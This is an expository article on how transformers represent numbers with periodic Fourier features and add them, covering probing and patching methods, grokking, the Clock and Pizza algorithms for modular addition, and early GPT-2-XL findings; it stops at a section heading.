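# Fourier Features and Helix-Shaped Number Representations in Language Model Addition

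## Background: number tokens, periodic features and causal tests

A Fourier feature is a part of a neural network's internal state that varies with a number as a regular wave. A wave of period 10 takes the same value at 7, 17 and 27. Large language models develop such features for whole numbers, and the strongest have periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) fitted these waves together with a slower one of period 100 and a straight-line component, and called the resulting shape a generalized helix. They argue that a model adds two numbers by combining the corresponding angles, roughly as one adds hours on a clock face. Other researchers think that models add with a large collection of narrower rules. Much of the debate is about whether models use the information researchers find inside them, since its presence alone doesn't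 show that they do.

### From "37+45=" to "82"

The models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens, units of text from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has a token for each two-digit number, "37+45=" becomes four tokens: 37, +, 45 and =. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector usually with thousands of entries, in a table. Nothing in the table's layout places 38 next to 37, so any order or periodicity among the number embeddings comes from training.

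From there on each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. For layer $l$ and position $i$ the update is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a_i^l$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^l$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads carry information between positions. Before any head acts, the vector at "=" contains no information about 37 or 45. A head at "=" compares the vector there with the vectors at all positions up to that point, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mixture of what it extracts from those positions to the vector at "=".

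The MLP works on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives its standard form as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. Each row of $W_1$ belongs to one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the entries of $h$ and passes it through the nonlinear function $\sigma$. The matrix $W_2$ then writes the neurons' outputs back into the stream. A purely linear layer can add two quantities on a straight line, but it cannot compute the products of sines and cosines required to combine angles.

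After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "=" by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities. If the model adds correctly, the token 82 has the highest logit. Because the final vector is a sum, researchers can split each logit into contributions from individual heads and MLPs if they treat layer normalization, a rescaling step, as fixed for the given input.

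### Whole-number tokens and digit tokens

Some language models have a single token for a number like 37, while others split it into digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a token for each integer from 0 to 361 (with a space in front), Pythia-6.9B for 0 to 557, and Llama-3.1-8B for 0 to 999. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found only single-digit tokens in Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, among others. Models with multi-digit tokens still have to split longer numbers. Llama-3.1-8B splits them from the left into groups of three digits, according to the analysis in *IGC* (2025), so 12345 becomes 123 and 45.

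A digit-token model receives "37+45=" as six tokens and produces 8 in one pass and 2 in the next, with the 8 already in its input. A whole-number model must produce 82 in a single pass. To test the effect of this difference, Baeumel and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on three-digit addition and varied the question and answer formats separately. What the models learned depended on the answer format. The answers were written with the units digit first. In models that answered digit by digit, a simple readout at "=" recovered the units digit and little else, while in models that answered with one token, all three digits became readable by the last layer.

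When the answer is a single token, the model must do the whole computation in one pass at the last-token position, which makes it much easier to study. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore kept both addends between 0 and 99, so that every sum fits in one token in all three of their models. Results from that setting may not carry over to Gemma or Qwen.

### Placing 27 on circles

A sine–cosine pair of period $T$ assigns to each number $n$ the point $(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}, \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T})$. These points lie on a circle of radius one. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ moves the point by $1/T$ of a full turn, and after $T$ steps it is back where it began. The position therefore depends only on the residue $n \bmod T$, the remainder on dividing $n$ by $T$. For 27:

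| Period | Residue of 27 | Angle | (cos, sin) | Other numbers at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | (−1, 0) | all odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12, 17, … |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 17, 37, 47, … |
| 100 | 27 | 97.2° | (−0.13, 0.99) | 127, 227, … |

At period 2, the sine is zero for every whole number, so the circle reduces to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd numbers.

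The period-100 circle gives every number below 100 its own point, but 27 and 28 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would make them hard to distinguish. On the period-10 circle they are 36° apart. The period-100 circle is good for approximate size, and the circles with shorter periods determine the last digit. Periods 2 and 5 are enough for this: 7, for example, is the only digit that is odd and leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5.

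### The Fourier transform over the integers

To find out which periods a set of embeddings contains, researchers apply the discrete Fourier transform along the number line. They take the embeddings of 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, multiply each by the value of a wave at that number, and add up the products. If the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave, the products accumulate; if not, they largely cancel. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write this as

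$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \mathbf{e}(n)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu n}, \qquad \nu = \frac{k}{N}, \quad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Here $\mathbf{e}(n)$ is the embedding of $n$, and the complex exponential combines a cosine and a sine of frequency $\nu$, or period $1/\nu$. The power at $\nu$ is $\lVert F_\nu \rVert^2$, summed over all entries of the embedding. A Fourier spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours. For real-valued embeddings, the frequencies $\nu$ and $1-\nu$ always have equal power, so they count as one period, and the shortest period that can appear is 2.

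The transform only tests periods of the form $N/k$. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore trimmed GPT-J's range to 360 numbers, because 360 has many divisors.

### What a last-digit code looks like

Suppose that some quantity $f(n)$ depends only on the last digit of $n$, and that $N$ is a multiple of 10. Write $n = r + 10m$, where $r$ is the last digit. The transform then splits into two factors:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \left( \sum_{r=0}^{9} f(r)\, e^{-2\pi i \nu r} \right) \left( \sum_{m=0}^{N/10-1} e^{-2\pi i (10\nu) m} \right).$$

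The second factor is a sum of $N/10$ arrows of length one, each rotated from the previous one by $10\nu$ full turns. If $10\nu$ is a whole number, all the arrows point the same way and the sum is $N/10$. Otherwise they spread evenly around the circle and cancel exactly. So power can be nonzero only at $\nu = 0, \frac{1}{10}, \frac{2}{10}, \dots, \frac{9}{10}$. The zero frequency is the constant average. Frequencies $\nu$ and $1-\nu$ have the same period, so the rest give the periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. Fu and colleagues prove more generally that the power away from these harmonics measures how much the embeddings vary among numbers with the same residue, and a pure last-digit code has no such variation.

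A last-digit code should therefore produce spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but these spikes don't determine its shape. For example, a code could have ten separate directions, one for each last digit, with 7 no nearer to 8 than to 2. This code isn't a circle, yet it has equal power at every multiple of $\frac{1}{10}$ from $\frac{1}{10}$ to $\frac{9}{10}$, so it has spikes at all five periods. A linear projection can even make it look circular, because it can send ten independent directions to any ten points in a plane, including ten points evenly spaced around a circle.

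The relative heights of the spikes are more informative. A single period-10 circle has a spike only at 10, while the ten-direction code also has one at 10/3. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found outliers at 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL. All four are last-digit periods, and the lack of an outlier at 10/3 may mean the code is something other than ten equidistant points. This evidence is weak, because Fu and colleagues found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a training corpus.

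### Reading information out: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to recover some property from a model's internal state while the model stays fixed. A linear probe for the last digit multiplies the state vector by a learned matrix to get a score for each of the ten digits, then picks the digit with the highest score. Probes can also test for a particular shape. Baeumel and colleagues used a circular probe, which maps the vector to a point in the plane and picks the digit with the nearest angle. It failed on their models with whole-number tokens in both question and answer, although the selected models got about 85% of sums right. They conclude that these models stored the answer's digits in some non-circular form. If so, a transformer can add fairly well without a circular code for those digits.

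The logit lens, which needs no training, multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix $W_U$, as though the model ended at that layer, to show which token the model would output. Zhou and colleagues also applied it to the output of a single attention or MLP layer to get that layer's score for every candidate answer. They then took the Fourier transform of the scores.

Neither method shows that the model uses what the method finds. With a hundred numbers and a residual stream of several thousand dimensions, a linear probe can typically fit any labelling of the numbers it trains on, even a random one, so only its accuracy on held-out numbers is informative. Barez and colleagues recommend a comparison with probes trained on random labels. But a probe that passes this test may still have detected something that only correlates with the property, or information left over from earlier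 processing that no later layer uses. For example, the last digit of 37 could be in the residual stream only because the embedding put it there.

A probe can decode information that the model does not use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, probes on the vectors for image patches containing objects decoded the total count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors between images no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly, but the swaps flipped the answer. In one test condition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a final-layer probe recovered the correct answer on 73.9% of the trials that the language model had answered incorrectly.

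### Intervening: ablation and activation patching

To learn what a model uses, one has to change something inside it and watch the output. Ablation removes a component by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for a model's activations. One can also remove a single direction $w$ from a vector $h$ by subtracting its projection:

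$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Removing the plane that holds a period-10 circle, for instance, should spoil last digits and leave the rough size of the answer alone.

Ablation can make a component seem more or less important than it is. Performance may drop because the edited vector is unlike any that occurs in the model's normal operation, or hold steady because other components compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

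Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces one natural state with another. Kantamneni and Tegmark first run the model on a clean prompt such as "37+45=" and save the residual stream at the token 37 after some layer. They then run it on a corrupted prompt such as "12+45=" and record the logit of the clean answer, 82. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run, replacing the vector at the token 12 with the saved one. The rise in the logit of 82 measures how much of the relevant information the saved vector carried. They average over 100 pairs of prompts.

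Pasting clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the answer, and pasting corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the clean states are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a component can pass one test and fail the other. If the output needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the answer, but restoring A alone does not recover it. If A and B are interchangeable, restoring A alone recovers the answer, but corrupting A alone does not break it. Both tests also apply only to what differs between the chosen prompts. When the corrupted prompt changes 37 to 12 but keeps the plus sign, patching cannot locate whatever identifies the task as addition.

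Partial patches are the most informative for periodic features. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "37+45=" but overwrites only the period-2, 5 and 10 coordinates of 37 with those of 58. If these coordinates supply the last digit and other parts of the state supply the size, the answer should change from 82 to 83. Patching the whole number would give 103. A specific predicted wrong answer is much less likely to occur by accident than a general loss of accuracy.

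Kantamneni and Tegmark pasted in the vector that their fitted formula predicts for 37 instead of the one the model had computed. If this restores the correct answer, the formula has kept the information that the later layers need. A successful patch does not show how those layers combine 37 with 45, since they could do so by adding angles or by using a lookup table.

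## 2022–2023: how small transformers learn modular addition

The idea that a neural network might add by combining angles came from studies of models far smaller than GPT-J, trained on an easier task. In modular addition, the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number $p$, called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way with a modulus of 12, so 7 + 8 is 3. With $p$ numbers, there are only $p^2$ possible addition problems. Researchers can train a network on some of them, test it on all the others, and then examine every weight.

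### Grokking and the first circles

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of this kind, with every number represented as an arbitrary symbol. In the most dramatic run, on division modulo 97, the network answered nearly all its training questions correctly within 1,000 steps but showed almost no sign of generalizing until step 100,000. It became nearly perfect on unseen questions only close to step 1,000,000. The paper named this late generalization grokking. It also plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found the numbers arranged in a ring, where each number differed from its neighbours by 8, but did not work out how the network used the ring.

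In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and projected its number embeddings onto the two directions in which they varied most. The projection looked random while the network was only memorizing, but formed a circle when the network generalized, reaching perfect accuracy on unseen questions.

Their explanation comes from a toy network that adds the two embeddings and passes the sum to a decoder. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If the embeddings satisfy $E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8$, the decoder receives the same input for both questions and so answers 5 + 9 correctly. For ordinary addition, enough such equalities force the embeddings onto evenly spaced points along a straight line. For modular addition, the toy network arranged them on a circle instead. On a circle, $E_5 + E_9$ and $E_6 + E_8$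 point the same way but differ in length, so the decoder must also learn to ignore length. The toy network shows why a regular arrangement helps, but it doesn't show what a transformer computes with that arrangement.

### The Clock, step by step

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first detailed answer in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, which took in "$a$ $b$ =" and output the sum modulo 113. Its neurons used the ReLU function, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it grokked after about 10,000 passes through that data. They called the model's procedure Fourier multiplication, and Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) renamed it the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

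The embedding first turns $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for $b$, for a few frequencies

$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{p},$$

where $k$ is a whole number. The corresponding period is $p/k$. Because $k$ is whole, adding $p$ to a number turns it through $k$ full circles and leaves it where it was. The remainder therefore needs no separate step: $a+b$ and $a+b-p$ have the same angle.

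Next the network needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Writing $x = w_k a$ and $y = w_k b$, these are

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y,$$
$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y.$$

Both right-hand sides consist of products, and adding the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ does not create any. An attention head can supply some, since it multiplies a vector by an attention weight and both can vary with the inputs. A neuron can supply others through its nonlinearity. The simplest case is a neuron that squares its input:

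$$(\cos x + \cos y)^2 = \cos^2 x + \cos^2 y + 2\cos x\cos y.$$

ReLU isn't a square, but its bend at zero has a similar effect. The product-to-sum identity shows what such a product contains:

$$\cos x \cos y = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y)\right].$$

The product of cosines contains equal parts of the wanted wave in $a+b$ and an unwanted wave in $a-b$. The product of sines is $\sin x \sin y = \frac12[\cos(x-y) - \cos(x+y)]$. Subtracting it from the product of cosines cancels the unwanted wave and leaves $\cos(x+y)$.

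To score a candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = \cos(w_k(a+b))\cos(w_k c) + \sin(w_k(a+b))\sin(w_k c).$$

This step needs no new products between inputs, because $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k c)$ are constants for each output token, and the network can store them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct sum. The network then adds the scores from all its frequencies.

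Take 7 + 8 modulo 12, with $k=1$, so that one step is 30°. The number 7 sits at 210°, with cosine −0.87 and sine −0.5. The number 8 sits at 240°, with cosine −0.5 and sine −0.87. The formulas give

$$\cos(x+y) = 0.43 - 0.43 = 0, \qquad \sin(x+y) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1,$$

which is the point at 90°, the position of 3. But 2 and 4 are only 30° away and score 0.87, so 3 wins by just 0.13. A second frequency helps. With $k=5$ each step is 150°, and the neighbours of 3 land almost opposite it:

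| Candidate $c$ | Score, $k=1$ | Score, $k=5$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 or 11 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 10 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer's lead over the closest wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. The lead is much smaller modulo 113 with a single frequency, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998 against the correct answer's 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the number after it would score about −2.

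### Ablations in the network that adds modulo 113

The embeddings had substantial power at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that maps neurons to logits was almost entirely a combination of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neuron activations onto these directions, the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ accounted for 93 to 98% of the variance in the projections. A weighted sum of the five score formulas accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits.

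The ablations are stronger evidence than these fits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the error measure that training minimizes) considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was mostly noise. Projecting the neuron activations onto the ten directions halved the loss. Deleting those directions raised it from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to 5.27, worse than guessing uniformly among 113 answers. The ten directions are thus sufficient and necessary in this network, which researchers can rarely show for a language model.

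The explanation of the neurons was less complete. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation, and replacing the real activations with the formulas' values raised the loss by only 3%. However, the formulas do not show how ReLU neurons come to compute them.

### What happens before the sudden jump

Once they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues measured two quantities on copies of the network saved earlier in training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the Clock forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

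Up to epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while restricted loss stayed high, so the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss were flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. Test loss then dropped suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the total size of the weights also fell sharply. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network had built the Clock before it grokked, and that the sudden drop in test loss came when it discarded the memorized answers.

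They attribute this to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training. The Clock gets the same answers as memorization with smaller weights, so weight decay pushes the network toward it. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues (2023) developed this explanation into a theory of competition between the two solutions. The theory correctly predicted that a network can lose its ability to generalize after gaining it (ungrokking) or stop at partial generalization (semi-grokking).

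Explicit weight decay may not be essential, however. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without some form of regularization, but Power and colleagues obtained their million-step example with none. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, so the delay is not inherent to arithmetic. They explain these results by the size of the weights. Researchers can compute the two loss measures only after they know the final frequencies, so they could not have used these measures to predict the jump.

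### The Pizza algorithm

The Clock requires computing products, and Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when a network has difficulty doing this. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention could only add the two embeddings. Both networks learned circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the one with constant attention did not use the Clock.

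Averaging the points for $a$ and $b$ on a circle gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

This is the sum-to-product identity. The direction of the average depends on $a+b$, but its length depends on $a-b$. For 7 and 8 modulo 12, at 210° and 240°, the average points towards 225° and has length 0.97. For 1 and 2, it points towards 45°. Both pairs sum to 3 modulo 12, and 45° and 225° lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is where the name Pizza comes from.

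Doubling the angle merges the two slices, since 2 × 45° and 2 × 225° are both equivalent to 90°, the position of 3. ReLU neurons can double an angle with absolute values, because $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$ and

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t,$$

with an error of at most 0.17. The trained network used a more elaborate combination of the same kind. The resulting score is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

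The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by the length of the average. This method fails when $a$ and $b$ lie opposite each other. Modulo 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both average to the centre of the circle, although one sum is 8 and the other 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but near-opposites still give short, unreliable averages. Several circles with different frequencies compensate, because a pair that is opposite on one is usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network's embeddings to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

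### Telling a Pizza from a Clock

Both algorithms start from circular embeddings, so Zhong and colleagues used two other tests to distinguish them. In the first, they compared how the logit of an answer responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. The two responses should be the same in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing $E_a$ depends on the coordinates of $E_b$ and vice versa. Their average cosine similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The high similarity under constant attention is better evidence against the Clock than for the Pizza in particular. It supports the Pizza only weakly because constant attention feeds the MLP the sum of the two embeddings, which makes nearly equal responses almost inevitable.

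The second test, which they treat as decisive for the Pizza, measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. They divided the logit's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation over all pairs, and called this ratio distance irrelevance. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if the difference doesn't matter. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

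They then trained many networks with attention somewhere between constant and ordinary. Networks with circular embeddings mostly learned the Pizza when the share of ordinary attention was below a certain threshold, and the Clock when it was above. The threshold was higher for wider networks. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, on different circles.

Most of the networks in these experiments did not have circular embeddings, even though circles seem well suited to modular addition. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed the strict test for circularity, and the share was between 6% and 12% with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

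### How ReLU neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP on every possible input and established that it doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the neurons do this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). In their constant-attention networks, nearly every neuron responded mainly to a single frequency. Neuron $i$ computed roughly $\mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(w(a+b)/2 + \phi_i)]$, multiplied by the length factor from the average, where the phase $\phi_i$ shifts the neuron's wave sideways. The neuron then contributed to each candidate $c$ in proportion to $\cos(wc + 2\phi_i)$, so its output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase.

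With enough neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum over neurons approaches an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

To see why, substitute $\theta = \phi + w(a+b)/2$. The second factor becomes $\cos(2\theta - w(a+b-c))$, which splits into a term with $\cos 2\theta$ and a term with $\sin 2\theta$. The sine term integrates to zero by symmetry. The cosine term leaves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ times the constant

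$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\cos 2\theta\, d\theta = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

where the product-to-sum identity turns $\cos\theta\cos 2\theta$ into $\frac12(\cos 3\theta + \cos\theta)$. Each neuron thus supplies one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. No neuron needs to multiply anything.

In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3 to 5%. From the weights alone, they proved a loose but nontrivial upper bound of 48 to 70% on this error. They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron with a dominant wave had matching input and output frequencies. Within those 100, errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases they checked.

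They also found that the final logits of their main Pizza network fitted the Clock's formula better than the Pizza's, with $R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86. The neurons carried a weaker second wave at double the main frequency, which adds a multiple of $-\cos(w(a-b))\cos(w(a+b-c))$ to the logits. This term favours the correct answer when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite, where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had obtained a 99% fit to the Pizza formula, but only after isolating one circle, which removes this correction. A good fit between logits and a formula is therefore poor evidence about how a network computed them. This also applies to larger models, where researchers have fewer ways to check.

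### Why training favours waves

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) addresses why a network learns waves rather than one of the many other ways to get every answer right, which the work above does not explain. It derives the waves from a general property of training. A network's margin is the smallest gap, across all questions, between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. With very weak regularization, the best network is the one with the largest margin for a given total size of weights.

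They solved this problem exactly for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, so that a neuron contributes $(u_a + v_b)^2\, w_c$ to the logit of $c$. Here $u$, $v$ and $w$ are lists of weights with one entry per number. They proved that if such a network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons and the largest margin, then each neuron's three lists are cosine waves of the same frequency, and the phases of $u$ and $v$ add up to the phase of $w$.

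Each neuron specializes in one frequency mainly because this gives a larger margin under the limit on weight size. A neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies the strengths of that frequency in $u$, $v$ and $w$. The limit applies to squared strengths. If a neuron uses only one frequency, the sum is $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$. If it divides its squared strength equally between two, each term is $(1/\sqrt2)^3 \approx 0.35$ and the sum is only 0.71. Other weight settings also give the correct answer to every question without using waves this way, but they have smaller margins.

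Morwani and colleagues found the predicted waves in networks they trained with squaring neurons, and nearly pure waves in networks with ReLU. The theorem also requires a network to use every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$, which is 56 frequencies for addition modulo 113. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used five, so this form of margin maximization explains the waves but not how many there are.

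### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one algorithm. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number used all frequencies. Adding either learned embeddings or a second hidden layer reduced the number of frequencies to a handful, and that number grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

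They also proved that a handful is enough. Suppose a network adds up the scores of $m$ randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least $\rho$, every wrong answer trails the correct one by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $p = 113$, $\rho = \frac12$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies suffice. They do not know why learned embeddings or extra depth make a network stop using the other frequencies.

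Their unifying idea is an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem applies to moduli that split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1. For example, the remainders modulo 7 and 13 determine a number modulo 91, so remainders of 3 and 10 leave only the number 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split this way, but a neuron with a given frequency is active only for answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, so it narrows the answer to an approximate group. Each frequency gives a different group, and only the correct answer belongs strongly to all of them.

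In support, they found that first-layer neurons in Clock transformers, Pizza transformers and plain MLPs all fit the same simple formula, a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in most settings. When they trained networks modulo 66, which is not prime, the networks preferred frequencies that divide 66 exactly. This is good evidence for a common structure. But the description is loose enough to cover any network that combines several waves, and it does not remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. Whether the networks learn one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the word "algorithm" should include.

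The same question arises for other operations. A group is a set with an operation like addition, and many groups can be represented by matrices that multiply in the same pattern. According to Morwani and colleagues, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) found that networks convert $a$ and $b$ to such matrices, multiply them, and score $c$ by how well it undoes the product. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and this reduces to the Clock. McCracken and colleagues agree instead with Stander and colleagues (2024), who studied networks trained to compose permutations and found neurons that sort the elements into subsets called cosets. For certain groups, Morwani and colleagues' theory predicts that each neuron uses only one matrix representation. The two views may be compatible, since such a neuron could still respond by coset. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets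 will turn up in all groups, but they did not test groups between modular addition and permutations.

### Multiplication in the wrong order

Multiplication modulo a prime seemed for a while to be an exception because two studies took the Fourier transform over the numbers in their usual order. The networks in those studies, which Nguyen (2026) cites in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, appeared to use all frequencies rather than a small set.

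For any prime modulus $p$, there is a number $g$ whose powers run through all the nonzero residues. Modulo 7, $g$ can be 3, whose powers from exponent 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then amounts to adding their exponents, 2 and 3, which gives exponent 5. The corresponding power is 5, which equals 12 modulo 7. Multiplying nonzero residues modulo $p$ is therefore the same as adding modulo $p-1$ with the numbers renamed, and the two tasks are identical for a network that receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Power and colleagues pointed this out in 2022.

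Nguyen trained a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues on multiplication modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by exponent before taking the Fourier transform. Sorting changed the spectrum from flat to one with four sharp peaks. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons each had over 85% of their power at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The pattern also appeared for ten primes and in about 80% of the training runs modulo 113. Nguyen did no ablations, so the evidence shows periodic structure but not that the network depends on it.

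The equivalence also suggests that multiplication should be about as hard to learn as addition. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the delay between memorizing and generalizing was about 30% shorter for transformers trained on multiplication than for those trained on addition. This difference may be due to chance, because there were only five multiplication runs and the standard deviation was half the mean.

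### From a closed table to ordinary sums

Language models have to do ordinary addition, which, unlike modular addition, doesn't wrap around. A circle of period 10 gives only the last digit of a sum, and one of period 100 gives only the last two, so 67 + 58 comes out as 25 instead of 125. A model that adds with circles therefore needs something else to determine the size of the answer. In the toy network of Liu and colleagues, ordinary addition produced a straight line rather than a circle.

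Language models are also trained differently. The small transformers saw a single addition table thousands of times, and all their weights were trained only for that table. A language model predicts years, prices, page numbers and only occasionally a sum, so neither the weight-decay argument nor the margin theorem applies to it directly. The frequencies also seem to have a different origin. In the 151 networks of Yip and colleagues, the key frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values, as expected for a prime modulus, where no frequency is special. Language models repeatedly learn periods 2, 5 and 10, which are tied to decimal notation.

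Language models may represent numbers on circles, as small transformers do, but use a different mechanism to add them. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that GPT-J uses the Clock, and the gated neurons of Llama-3.1-8B can multiply two signals directly, which ReLU neurons cannot. But GPT-J has 28 layers, and Zhong and colleagues found fewer circular embeddings in networks with two to four layers than in one-layer networks.

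## 2024: periodic features found in GPT-2-XL

In June 2024, Zhou and colleagues looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, a pretrained language model, as it did ordinary addition. OpenAI released the model in 2019, with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers found short waves that give the last digit of the sum and long waves that give its approximate size, which a circle of period 10 cannot give.

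### Fine-tuning on sums up to 520

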